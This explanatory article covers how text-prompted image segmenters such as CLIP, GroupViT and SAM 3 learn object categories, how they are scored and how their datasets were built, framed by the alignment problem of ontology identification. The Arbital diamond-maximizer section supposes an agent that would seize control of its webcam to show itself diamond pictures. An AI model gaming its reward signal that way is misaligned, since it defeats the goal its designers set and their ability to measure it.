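# Segmentation models trained on human labels and captions, and whether they give AI systems the objects humans value

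## What does it mean to give an AI human objects?

Image segmentation divides a picture into the objects and materials it shows. A model that does this, called a segmenter, takes an image and returns masks. A mask is the set of pixels that belong to one object, such as every pixel of a dog and none of the carpet. The leading segmenters learn from masks that people drew or checked, and from captions, the short texts that people write to describe pictures. Their masks therefore tend to follow human categories, such as dogs and chairs, and seldom join part of a dog to part of a chair.

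Some people who work on AI safety see this as a partial answer to an old worry that a capable machine might describe the world in terms so unlike ours that a goal about dogs or people would have nothing in that description to refer to. Whether they are right depends on what a model learns when it is trained to produce such masks.

### Masks, names and overlap

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as "dog" or "grass", so two dogs lying side by side become a single "dog" region. Instance segmentation tells the two dogs apart. In *Panoptic Segmentation*, Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) combined the tasks by giving each pixel both a class from a fixed list and a number for the individual object. Dog pixels with the same number belong to the same dog. The number doesn't matter for "stuff" like grass or sky, which people don't count.

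In this scheme, the dataset's creator chooses the list of classes and decides which are countable things and which are stuff. Pixels that fit no class can be labeled "void", which removes them from the scoring, so a model isn't penalized for how it handles an object that the list leaves out.

Class-agnostic segmentation models find boundaries without using a list of classes or naming what they find. The Segment Anything Model, which Meta released in 2023, works this way and produces precise masks "irrespective of class" (*OV-Stitcher*, 2026).

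Researchers judge a model's mask by comparing it with one that a person drew or approved. The usual score is intersection over union, the number of pixels the two masks share divided by the number that fall in at least one of them. Suppose a person's mask of a dog has 10,000 pixels, the model's has 9,000, and they share 8,000. The two masks cover 10,000 + 9,000 − 8,000 = 11,000 pixels in total, so the score is 8,000 / 11,000, or about 0.73. Kirillov and colleagues count a predicted object as a match when the score exceeds 0.5, so this one would match. But the score weighs all pixels equally, so it would be the same whether the 2,000 pixels the model missed were a thin rim around the whole dog or its tail and a hind leg.

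The same paper separates how well a model outlines objects from how well it recognises them. For example, in a picture of three dogs, a model might find two, with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.7, miss the third, and mark a rug as a dog. Its segmentation quality is the average overlap of the matches, 0.75. Its recognition quality is the number of matches divided by the sum of the matches, half the missed dogs and half the false detections, which gives 2 / (2 + ½ + ½), or about 0.67. The product, 0.5, is the overall score for the class "dog". The two factors are not fully independent, because the average overlap leaves out any dog the model missed.

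A model with a fixed list of categories has a closed vocabulary. An open-vocabulary segmenter accepts any word or short phrase as a category, even if nobody drew training masks for it. *Open Vocabulary Panoptic Segmentation With Retrieval Augmentation* (2026) describes the common two-stage design. A class-agnostic model first proposes masks. A vision-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP, trained on images paired with text, then finds the category that best fits each masked region. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that takes a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every object that matches it.

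High scores on existing tests are weak evidence that open-vocabulary models can segment unfamiliar concepts. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Stepping Out of Similar Semantic Space for Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, found that the categories in existing test sets closely resemble those in the training data, and that many are the same.

### The diamond maximizer

An object ontology is the set of objects and categories that a person or system uses to describe the world. A family's ontology includes the dog, the sofa and the baby, but a machine may not represent any of these in a form that a programmer could identify. This makes it hard to define the machine's goals in terms of them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced this problem to the AI literature, and the standard example is a machine that makes diamonds.

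Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, poses the puzzle of building a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. It uses diamond because the amount can be defined precisely, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, without first defining happiness or fairness. The puzzle also assumes the machine has practically unlimited computing power. The remaining problem is how the machine would identify the diamonds in the world.

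A companion entry, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its sensor readings. One of these programs could well contain an atom-by-atom model of the surroundings, but the programmers don't know the model's format and have no rule for calculating the amount of diamond from it. They know only the format of the webcam feed. If they rewarded the agent for pictures of diamonds, it would do best by getting control of the webcam and showing it such pictures.

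Suppose the programmers instead specify the format of the machine's world model. They know about atoms but not nuclei, so the model consists of atoms, each with a type number. Carbon is type 6. The machine can then easily count diamond by looking for type-6 objects bonded to four other type-6 objects. But when it learns nuclear physics, its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and no type-6 objects.

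Soares (2015) writes in *The Value Learning Problem* that the machine might find no carbon in its best description of the world, and so rate all outcomes under that description equally. Its behaviour would then depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist undetected somewhere. A person would simply conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital's entry has no formula for that step, and Soares thought that even getting close to one would take new ideas.

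Giving an AI human objects means solving the ontology identification problem. People state a goal using one description of the world, and the machine has to find the same things in its own description.

In very small worlds, a program can translate a goal from one model of the world to another. De Blanc imagined an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and aims to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program searched for the translation between the two models that best preserved the effects of each move and what the agent would see. The best result of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle ones. This kept the goal at the right-hand end, where a person would put it. The similar structure of the two models helped. De Blanc considered the method ad hoc and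 too demanding to compute for large ontologies.

The trouble can also start before any revolution in physics. According to Arbital's entry, a learning machine will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before it discovers anything about what they are made of.

### Why labelled pictures look like a shortcut

One commenter beneath the Arbital entry thinks the puzzle arises mostly from its choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, and in the commenter's view everyone already agrees that this won't work for real goals. A machine that learned from perception what a word refers to could use the same mechanism to identify the referent again when its model of physics changed.

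Segmenters learn their categories from examples that people supply, so the programmer never has to define a dog. The hope is that they learn the human concept from those examples. Soares had already suggested that goals might be learned in a similar way, since engineers can train a system to recognise cats in a video stream even though writing a formal test for them is difficult if not impossible. A segmenter goes further than a plain recogniser because it also links the word to a patch of pixels and, with a depth camera, to a region of the room.

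Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and machines need shared concepts before they can share values, and they count models that learn jointly from images and text as a step in that direction. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes a scenario in which a model first learns from a very large body of images, text and other data. This gives it a "latent ontology" that includes a diamond concept close to the human one, and rewards later attach to that concept. The scenario relies on the idea of natural abstractions, that different learners converge on the same concepts. The essay leaves open how to ensure that the diamond concept forms.

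There is some evidence that vision models do not automatically learn human-like categories. Google DeepMind (2025) found a systematic mismatch between people and many kinds of vision model. One model's internal map mixed animals, food and furniture together until an alignment method sorted them into clear groups. So researchers can push a model towards human categories, at least as far as such maps show. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, is less encouraging about what better data can achieve. It considers a series of richer training datasets and argues that none is enough, with ontology identification as the case where they fail.

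### The family's dog

Suppose a home robot's owners tell it to keep the family's dog safe. The robot has a camera and a segmenter, which it prompts with the word "dog".

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built something close to this. In their system, a language model turns a spoken-style instruction into a short form with fields for the kind of rule, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. For the dog, the form might call for a gap of half a metre and a slow approach. A segmenter based on CLIP marks roughly where the named object is. To get accurate edges, the system uses a panoptic segmenter, which doesn't supply the name, and keeps the panoptic regions whose overlap with the CLIP mask exceeds a threshold. It then uses depth readings inside the mask to place the object on a map. A safety filter simulates possible movements a short way ahead and overrides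 the planned command if that command would leave too little margin.

Feng and colleagues formulate the problem for a static environment, with rules like moving slowly near a crib. The family's request is harder because a dog moves. Even when the dog is asleep, the robot has to draw the right boundary around it, put it in the right category and give it the right value, and it can succeed at any one of these while failing at another.

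The boundary is right when the mask ends where the dog ends. If the mask with the overlap of 0.73 is missing the dog's tail, a robot that stays half a metre from the mask may come much closer than that to the dog. Some objects have no single correct boundary. Carion and colleagues give the example of a "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. It is similarly unclear whether a dog's mask should include its collar and lead.

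A segmenter can trace an object perfectly and still give it the wrong category. It might label a plush toy a dog, or label the dog a cushion, in which case the safety filter has no rule that applies to it. A model can also apply the right category for the wrong reason. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. Such a model gives the same answers as a person as long as wolves stand in snow and other animals do not. The prompt "dog" also leaves out part of what the owners asked for, because they wanted their own dog kept safe and the prompt picks out every dog in view.

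Even if the outline and the name are both correct, they give the robot only the dog's location. Soares points out that a recognition system classifies images, whereas a system that learns goals has to classify outcomes, and safety depends on outcomes. The form that the language model fills in reduces "safe" to a distance and a speed, and a robot could respect both and still shut the dog in a hot room.

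Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, describe a robot that must carry a hot drink past a person or a dog without spilling it on anyone. What happens to the dog depends on how the engineers encoded that requirement, what the robot observes and which action it selects. Tsai and colleagues stress that success at one step does not ensure success at the next. The encoded rule may leave out the dog, or the observation may be out of date. In another of their examples, a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot can recognise both objects and still drag the pitcher off the table without ever touching it.

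Value also includes how much the dog matters, which a segmentation mask doesn't specify. ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal-care robots, addresses hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property. It therefore covers protecting the dog, but not what a robot should do when it can save only the dog or the television. Arbital's entry shows how a question of category can become one of value. Once the diamond maximizer's model includes neutrons, something has to determine whether carbon-14, which is heavier but forms the same bonds, still counts as carbon. The entry compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even if people knew all the facts about the chimpanzee's brain, they would still have to decide how much to care about it. A machine that could work out what its owners would decide still might not act on it. As Soares argues, a system can understand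 an intention perfectly well without having anything in it that makes it act accordingly.

People hold two views of what segmentation models learn from human masks and captions. One is that a model trained on enough of them learns the human categories themselves. The robot's "dog" would then pick out what the family means by the word, and the remaining work would be to make the robot treat the dog well. The other view is that the model learns only the labels, so it agrees with people on the kinds of pictures they labelled but isn't guaranteed to pick out the same things elsewhere.

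## How do text-prompted segmenters learn to find objects?

A text-prompted segmenter has to connect a word with a set of pixels, and people rarely record that connection. Captions are plentiful but describe whole pictures, while masks, which mark exact pixels, are slow to draw. Carion and colleagues found that annotators working from scratch took almost four minutes on average to mask everything in a picture that matched one food or drink phrase. Developers therefore tend to train on captions first and masks afterwards, with a different training objective at each stage.

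### Matching pictures with captions

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) made captions the usual starting point for text-prompted segmenters. One of its two networks, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other, the text encoder, turns a caption into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together, in large batches, on 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

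For each picture, training compares its vector v with the vector of every caption in the batch and computes a loss, a number that training tries to make small. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) writes this contrastive loss as

loss = −log [ exp(v·t / τ) / Σⱼ exp(v·tⱼ / τ) ]

Here t is the vector of the picture's own caption, and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The product v·t measures how similar the two vectors are, and the temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity matters. The fraction is the right caption's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1. CLIP also compares each caption with every picture in the same way and averages the two losses.

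Suppose a batch of three captioned pictures includes one of a dog asleep on a sofa. After dividing by τ, its similarity scores are 4 with its own caption, 2 with "a cat on a windowsill" and 0 with "a red bus in the rain". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the right caption's share is 54.6 / 63, or 0.87, and the loss is 0.14. If the cat caption had also scored 4, the share would drop to about a half and the loss would rise to 0.70.

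CLIP's loss rewards telling a picture's own caption from the others in the batch, but doesn't directly reward finding the objects in the picture. If only one picture in the batch contains a sofa, and it shows a dog on that sofa, the encoders can match it to its caption by the sofa alone. That shortcut becomes less useful over many batches, because sofas and dogs also appear separately, so the encoders do better if they respond to each one separately. What CLIP learns about "dog" therefore depends on what else appears in photographs with dogs, and on which other captions are in the same batch.

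### Two routes from captions to masks

CLIP represents a picture as a single vector, which doesn't record where anything is. GroupViT, which Jiarui Xu and colleagues published in 2022, learns to produce masks with captions as its only labels. It cuts the picture into small square patches and adds extra vectors called group tokens. In two rounds, it assigns each patch to the group token it most resembles and merges each group, leaving eight segments. It then averages the segments into one vector for the whole picture and learns to match that vector to the caption's, using a loss like CLIP's.

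The loss depends on the grouping, so training adjusts the grouping too. A segment that mixes dog patches with sofa patches makes the caption harder to match, so the groups tend to come to match things that captions mention separately. To name the segments, a user supplies words such as "dog" and "sofa", and the model labels each segment with the word whose vector is closest to the segment's own.

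GroupViT uses no hand-drawn masks, so it is a fairly pure test of how much a model can learn about objects from captions. It learns roughly where things are. But the loss doesn't reward accurate edges, and it does little to make the model separate two dogs that share a caption, or a dog from the lead that usually comes with it.

The other route is the two-stage design described earlier, in which a class-agnostic model proposes masks and CLIP names them. CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for the region inside each mask, and the system picks the candidate name whose text vector is closest. In a common variant, described in *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026), an open-vocabulary detector such as Grounding DINO draws a box around whatever matches the text, and a segmenter turns the box into a mask.

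Naming is often the weak step. *WOW-Seg* (2026) tested a CLIP model that was given the correct masks and only had to name them. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, it scored 22.5 out of 100 on panoptic quality, the product of segmentation and recognition quality. On ADE20K, which has a more varied mix of scenes, it scored 36.9. The outlines were already right, so the missing points are almost all naming errors. *WOW-Seg*'s own model, built to recognise regions, reached 65.8 on Cityscapes. One likely reason for the gap is that CLIP learned from whole pictures, which don't look much like a patch of road cut out of its street.

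Another weakness of naming by the closest match is that the system has to pick a name from the list, even if none fits. If the list includes "dog" and "sofa" but not "plush toy", the system may well label a plush toy as a dog.

### Clicks before words

Meta's Segment Anything Model, or SAM (2023), improved the outlining half of the job. A user points at an object with a click or a box. A large image encoder processes the picture, a small prompt encoder turns the click or box into vectors, and a light decoder combines the two into masks. Because the image encoder runs only once per picture, the user can keep clicking and see a new mask almost immediately.

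A click on a bicycle's tyre could mean the tyre or the whole bicycle. SAM returns several masks, each with an estimate of how well it overlaps the intended object. In training, only the mask closest to the annotator's counts towards the loss, so the other outputs can specialise in other interpretations of the click. Carion and colleagues report that SAM's average overlap with the correct mask across 37 datasets was 58.5% after one click and 77.0% after three. Part of that improvement comes from more accurate edges, and part from the extra clicks making it clearer which object the user means.

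SAM's developers included text prompts in their original definition of the task but did not fully develop them. SAM 2 (2024) extended the method to video but still relied on clicks, boxes and masks. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* uses an orchard to illustrate how SAM 3 differs. SAM 2 outlines an apple when given a box around it, but it cannot distinguish apples from leaves or blossom. SAM 3 finds all the ripe apples when given the words "ripe apples".

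### Inside SAM 3

Meta released SAM 3 in November 2025, and Carion and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The model has about 850 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. About 450 million are in the image encoder, about 300 million are in the text encoder, and only about 100 million are in the parts that find and track objects.

In the first stage of training, the image and text encoders learn from 5.4 billion images paired with captions, using a contrastive objective like CLIP's. The second stage adds the detector and trains it together with the encoders on images with phrases and masks, some from people and some from other models. The third stage is much shorter and uses only the best data, in which a person or a model has checked that the masks cover every instance of the phrase. The fourth stage trains the video tracker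 and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

When a user types "dog", the text encoder turns the word into vectors and the image encoder does the same for the picture. A fusion encoder then uses the prompt to adjust each part of the picture's representation, so the features that reach the next step already depend on the word "dog".

A decoder then uses 200 object queries, which are vectors learned in training that each serve as a slot for one candidate object. The queries draw information from the fused image features and from each other, which helps prevent two of them from representing the same dog. Over six layers, each query refines a box around its candidate and a score for how well the candidate matches the phrase. A mask head then turns each query into a mask. A separate output labels every pixel as matching the phrase or not, without distinguishing individual dogs.

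During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated dog with the query that fits it best. If the picture has two dogs, the two paired queries are trained to predict a match and reproduce the annotators' boxes and masks, and the unpaired ones are trained to predict no match. One part of the mask loss, the focal loss, is computed at each pixel and gives more weight to pixels the model gets badly wrong. Another part, the Dice loss, is 1 minus twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two masks' sizes. For the earlier dog, with masks of 10,000 and 9,000 pixels that share 8,000, it is 1 − 16,000 / 19,000, or 0.16. Both losses fall as the predicted mask gets closer to the one in the training data, whether a person or a machine drew it.

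A user can also draw a box around an example instead of typing a word, which helps when the word is obscure. Given a box around one dog, SAM 3 looks for all the dogs in the picture.

Captions still matter a good deal after mask training. Carion and colleagues did smaller training runs with different encoders and compared them on cgF1, a score from 0 to 100 explained below. The pair of encoders trained together on captions scored 43.2. When they kept the image encoder but replaced the text encoder with one that had not been trained with it, the score fell to 38.1. With a text encoder of that kind and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, the score was 35.3. Much of the benefit therefore came from starting with encoders that already represented words and pictures in the same space.

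Small changes in a prompt's wording can make these models fail, though. Users of CLIP often write "a photo of a dog" rather than "dog", because it resembles a caption. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM 3 returned no masks for prompts of that form on any of the images tested, and attributes this to the model's training on bare phrases. Most people would take both prompts to mean the same dog, although the longer one literally asks for a photograph, so an empty result isn't absurd.

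### The presence score

A query has to decide two things, whether there is a dog in the picture and whether its own candidate is that dog. The first often depends on the whole scene and the second on a small part of it. Carion and colleagues found it counterproductive to make each query do both. SAM 3 therefore has a separate presence token, a vector whose only job is to estimate the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the picture. All 200 queries share its answer:

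p(match) = p(match given the phrase is present) × p(phrase is present)

Suppose the home robot from the previous section sees the dog asleep next to a plush toy. The presence score for "dog" is 0.95. The query on the real dog scores 0.90 and the query on the toy scores 0.40. Multiplying each by the presence score gives final scores of 0.86 for the dog and 0.38 for the toy. With a cut-off of 0.5, the robot gets a mask only for the dog.

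Now the dog leaves the room. The toy becomes the best candidate, and its query might score 0.70, since that score measures only how likely the toy is to be the dog if there is a dog. But the presence score has dropped to 0.10, so the final score is 0.07 and the robot gets no mask.

The same multiplication can make the model miss a real dog. If the dog is half under a blanket and the presence score is only 0.50, even a query that scores 0.90 ends up at 0.45, below the cut-off. Because the presence score applies to every query, a low one removes every dog in the picture.

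SAM 3 uses pictures where nothing matches the phrase to train only the presence token, not the queries' match scores. When the researchers also trained the queries to reject candidates in such pictures, cgF1 fell from 54.0 to 52.2. In a separate comparison with shorter training runs, adding the presence token raised cgF1 from 50.7 to 52.2. The token made the model better at judging whether the phrase applied, but slightly worse at finding the right masks when it did.

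### What the benchmark measures

Carion and colleagues built the SA-Co benchmark to test SAM 3. Its most carefully annotated part, SA-Co/Gold, has about 52,000 phrases, and in about 84% of its image-phrase pairs the phrase doesn't apply to the picture. The main score, cgF1 (classification-gated F1), has two parts, and both are computed using only masks with a confidence of at least 0.5.

The first part, pmF1, measures masks in pictures where the phrase applies. The scoring program pairs predicted masks with correct ones and accepts a pair if they overlap enough. It counts the accepted masks (TP), the false ones (FP) and the missed objects (FN) over the whole test, and computes 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It does this for ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and averages the results, so a sloppy outline earns partial credit.

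The second part measures presence alone, and any mask at all counts as a "yes". The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The letters now count pictures, and TN is the number of pictures where the model correctly returned nothing. Suppose a test has 100 pictures, 20 with a dog and 80 without. A model returns masks in 18 of the 20 and in 4 of the 80. Then MCC = (18 × 76 − 4 × 2) / √(22 × 20 × 80 × 78), or 0.82. A model that never returned a mask would be right on 80 of the 100 pictures but would get no credit under MCC.

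That 0.82 is also SAM 3's presence score on SA-Co/Gold. Its pmF1 in the same evaluation was 65.9%, so

cgF1 = 100 × 0.659 × 0.82 ≈ 54

In the paper's main results, SAM 3 scores 54.1, against an estimated 72.8 for people. OWLv2, the strongest earlier model in the comparison, scored 24.6. The human estimate is generous because it uses the two of three annotators who agreed best on each phrase, but SAM 3 is also scored against whichever annotator it matched best. People scored 77.0% on masks and 0.94 on presence. SAM 3 would score about 62 if it matched people only on presence, and about 63 if it matched them only on masks, so the two weaknesses lower its score by about the same amount.

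On LVIS, an older test with about 1,200 categories, the usual measure is average precision, which is higher when a model ranks its correct masks above its wrong ones. Without training on LVIS, SAM 3 scored 48.5 for masks in the paper's results table (48.8 in the introduction). The paper gives the previous best as 38.5. APE-D, which had trained on part of LVIS, scored 53.0, so training on a test's categories still helps.

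### Where a category stops

A picture of a Siamese cat labeled "Siamese cat" gives a model an example of what to find, but less information about what to exclude. A model could learn to mask every cat when prompted with "Siamese cat" and still be right about every picture whose only cats are Siamese.

To correct this, Carion and colleagues added hard negatives, phrases that don't apply to a picture but that an earlier version of SAM 3 had drawn masks for. They found candidates by looking up neighbouring concepts in a large catalogue, so that "gray Siamese cat" might lead to "tabby cat", "dog" or "Chihuahua", and by using a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, to suggest lookalikes. They kept a candidate if SAM 3 masked much the same pixels for it as for the right phrase, and people or AI models then checked that it didn't apply to the picture.

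The researchers varied how many of these phrases each training picture had:

| Hard negatives per picture | Presence (MCC) | Masks (pmF1) | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

Training with hard negatives, or wrong phrases for a picture, hardly changed the mask score, because the model could already outline objects about as well without them. It mainly improved the model's ability to return nothing when it should, and most of that improvement came from the first five wrong phrases per picture.

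This suggests that captions and positive examples teach a model what typical members of a category look like, and that much of the category's boundary comes from contrasts that somebody chose to include in the training data. In SAM 3's main high-quality training set, 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs are negatives. The model learned that a tabby isn't a Siamese because its training data included that comparison or a similar one. Where the data has no such comparison, the boundary depends on the encoders and the nearest other examples.

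The ablation is limited evidence. Its training runs were shorter than the released model's, and the benchmark contains many hard negatives, so it measures the gain on the kind of case the training targeted. A need for contrasting examples also doesn't prove that the model lacks the human concept, since children who call every four-legged animal a dog learn from being told that a particular animal is a cow, too.

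*Falcon Perception* (2026), from the Falcon Vision Team at TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a rival model that depends on negatives even more. It is a single network that lists objects one after another, much as a language model produces words, and it must output "present" or "absent" before it locates anything. Without explicit negatives in training, its cgF1 falls to zero. The Falcon team says SAM 3 does better without them because most of its 200 queries learn to report no match even in pictures where the phrase applies. If the phrase is "dog" and the picture shows a dog on a sofa, for example, queries that cover the sofa learn to report no match.

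### Results in late 2026

Meta's update to SAM 3, *SAM 3.1*, uses shared memory to track many objects together in video more quickly. SAM 3's main competition on still images has come from more general models.

Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, turned Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro into a segmenter, Vision Banana, by mixing a small amount of vision data into its usual training. The user asks for a picture in which, for example, the skateboard is pure yellow, and a simple program collects the yellow pixels into a mask. On Cityscapes, Vision Banana scored 69.9, compared with 65.2 for SAM 3 and 84.2 for a specialist model trained on Cityscapes. On SA-Co/Gold, with a Gemini language model added, it scored 47.5. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), an openly released version of the approach, followed in November. It describes its models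 as competitive across tasks but limited mainly by the open image generators they start from, which are weaker at perception than Nano Banana Pro.

| System | Masks (pmF1) | Presence (MCC) | cgF1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (estimate) | 77.0 | 0.94 | 72.8 | Carion and colleagues |
| SAM 3 with a Llama model checking presence | 70.8 | 0.86 | 61.2 | Carion and colleagues |
| SAM 3 | 66.1 | 0.82 | 54.1 | Gabeur and colleagues |
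| Vision Banana with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.0 | 0.84 | 47.5 | Gabeur and colleagues |
| Falcon Perception | 62.1 | 0.64 | about 40 | *Falcon Perception* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with SAM drawing the masks | 41.1 | 0.79 | about 32 | *Falcon Perception* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.1 | 0.29 | 13.0 | Gabeur and colleagues |

Each of the two approximate scores is the product of the columns to its left. SAM 3 has an advantage in this table because it trained on data from the same sources as the benchmark, and Vision Banana didn't. Even so, general models are now close to SAM 3 in judging whether an object is present, and Vision Banana with Gemini is slightly ahead. The general models lose most of their points on the masks.

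Falcon Perception's developers also report that their model scores 68.0 against SAM 3's 62.3. That score averages over image-phrase pairs, so a picture with one dog counts as much as a picture with fifty. SAM 3 leads on pmF1, which counts every mask equally.

A general model can also draw the outlines itself. *LLMSeg* (Hamdi, 2026) does this with Gemini 3.7 Flash, with no added segmentation component and no extra training. The model first gives a box for each object, then lists points for a closed curve around it. Code fills in the curve to make a mask, lays the mask over the picture, and sends the result back to the model. The model then marks where the outline is wrong and redraws those parts, for up to eight rounds.

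On ReasonSeg, a test with indirect requests such as "the food that the bird likes to eat", this method reached an overlap of 71.5%. The same Gemini model using SAM 3 as a tool reached 62.0%, while SAM 3 alone, which was built for short noun phrases, reached 9.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 13.3% when it produced masks directly. On RefCOCO, which describes objects more plainly, the combination with SAM 3 was still ahead on most of the splits. SAM 3 also takes far less compute, needing about 30 milliseconds per picture on a high-end chip, whereas Hamdi's method can take up to 18 calls to a large model.

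Other work has extended SAM 3 beyond nouns for objects. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) prompted it with several concepts for one picture, and it responded only to "sofa" and "mirror". They then trained a copy of part of the model, with a new presence decoder that learned from checked negatives. The resulting model could also mask things like shadows and transparent objects, though its mask for "shadow" included a dark sofa.

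*Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) tested prompts about what things are for, how they are arranged and whether they are safe. SAM 3's average overlap with the correct masks was 39.7% on one set of pictures and 35.4% on a second set that people had annotated. A model trained for such prompts reached 70.8% and 67.4%.

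## Whose categories are in the training data?

A text-prompted segmenter learns the limits of "dog" from the examples and contrasts in its training data. Creating that data involves choosing "dog" as a category and drawing or approving the masks. In the early datasets, small groups of researchers and paid workers made those decisions. Models trained on human judgments now make most of them.

### How the early datasets chose their classes

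Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) wanted the categories in *Microsoft COCO* to be ones that a four-year-old would recognise. They took 272 candidates from an earlier dataset, a list of frequent words for visible things, and children aged 4 to 8, who named every object they saw indoors and outdoors. The researchers then voted on each one, considering how common, useful and varied the categories were, and settled on 91. They kept to the level at which people usually name things, so the list has "dog" rather than "mammal" or "German shepherd".

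Only 80 of COCO's 91 categories got masks in the first release. It omitted shoes because they were too numerous, hair brushes because they were too rare, and mirrors, windows, doors and street signs because they were ambiguous and hard to label. A model's COCO score therefore doesn't measure whether it identifies mirrors as people do.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the pictures. Eight workers checked each picture for categories. Before drawing masks, workers had to pass a training task that about two-thirds failed. One worker drew each mask, and three to five others judged it.

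Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, relabelled COCO's images with a much longer list of categories. The first full version has 1,203, according to *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels* (2022). Each category is an entry in WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms under a shared definition. Annotators marked an object and picked a name for it from the list. The team ran this step twice and kept only the categories chosen both times, so two people had to agree on a name independently.

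With so many classes, one object can have several correct names. A canoe is also a boat, and LVIS counts a toy deer as both a toy and a deer. LVIS tests each class only on pictures that annotators have checked for that class, so a model doesn't lose points for a correct name that nobody recorded. This design also let the team skip ambiguous pictures and keep only labels that annotators agreed on well enough.

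ADE20K, a dataset from MIT, started without a fixed list of classes. One expert annotator outlined and named almost everything in about 25,000 pictures. *A Survey on Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Image Segmentation in Real-Time* (2020) counts nearly 2,700 classes in the dataset. For the benchmark, the dataset's creators kept the 150 classes that covered the most pixels, which favours large things over small ones, regardless of how much people care about them.

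A class in ADE20K means roughly whatever the dataset's one annotator applied it to. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets* (2022) describes a method for finding wrong labels. The researchers found no descriptions of ADE20K's classes, so they inferred the meanings from the labels. They judged that about half of the 200 labels their method flagged were wrong. The error rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower, since the method selects labels that are likely to be wrong.

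Models can learn a dataset's annotation conventions along with its categories. LVIS masks, for instance, are simple polygons without holes, so the gap inside a mug's handle would count as mug. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced SAM, compared it with a model trained on LVIS, prompting SAM with that model's boxes. The LVIS-trained model matched LVIS's masks slightly better, with an average precision of 46.6 against SAM's 44.7. But people who rated the masks without knowing the dataset's conventions preferred SAM's. The researchers suspect that the LVIS-trained model had learned LVIS's quirks.

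### How much of SA-1B people made

SAM's dataset, SA-1B, has 1.1 billion masks on 11 million photographs. Meta used 130 annotators, all based in Kenya, for the first two of the three stages of building it.

In the first stage, annotators clicked on objects and an early version of SAM, trained on older public datasets, suggested outlines, which the annotators could fix with a brush and an eraser. Meta encouraged them to mark things they could name or describe, starting with the most prominent, but didn't record the names. This stage yielded 4.3 million masks. In the second stage, a model generated the masks it could predict with high confidence and people added the objects it had missed. This yielded another 5.9 million masks.

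In the last stage, SAM generated masks without human annotators. The researchers placed a 32 × 32 grid of points on every picture, ran SAM at each point, and kept the masks that were stable and had high confidence scores. This stage produced 99.1% of the masks, and Meta released only those, so no mask in the public dataset comes directly from a person.

SA-1B has no category names either, but models trained on it learn a way of dividing pictures into objects. It comes from what 130 people marked when Meta asked them to mark every object they could identify. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. One annotator might put a pair of boots in a single mask, while another might give each boot its own.

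To check the automatic masks, Meta asked its annotators to correct about 50,000 of them. In 94% of cases, the corrected mask and the original overlapped by more than 90%. Earlier studies put the overlap between two people's masks of the same object at 85–91%. This comparison overstates how well the model agrees with people, though, because the annotators started from the model's outline. Someone correcting the edge of a mask that covers two boots may not think to split it into two masks.

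### SAM 3's data engine

SAM 3 needed training data with words as well as masks. Carion and colleagues produced it with a "data engine", a loop in which models propose labels and people or other models check them. SAM 3 then trains on the results and proposes the next labels.

In phase 1, a captioning model described random pictures from the web, and a parser extracted noun phrases from the captions. An existing detector and SAM 2 proposed masks for each phrase. Some annotators accepted or rejected each mask, and others decided whether the accepted masks covered every instance of the phrase. If they didn't, annotators added or repaired masks by clicking with the original SAM. They could also reject phrases that don't refer to a set of objects, such as "it" or "blue", and phrases they were still unsure about after looking them up. This phase produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs.

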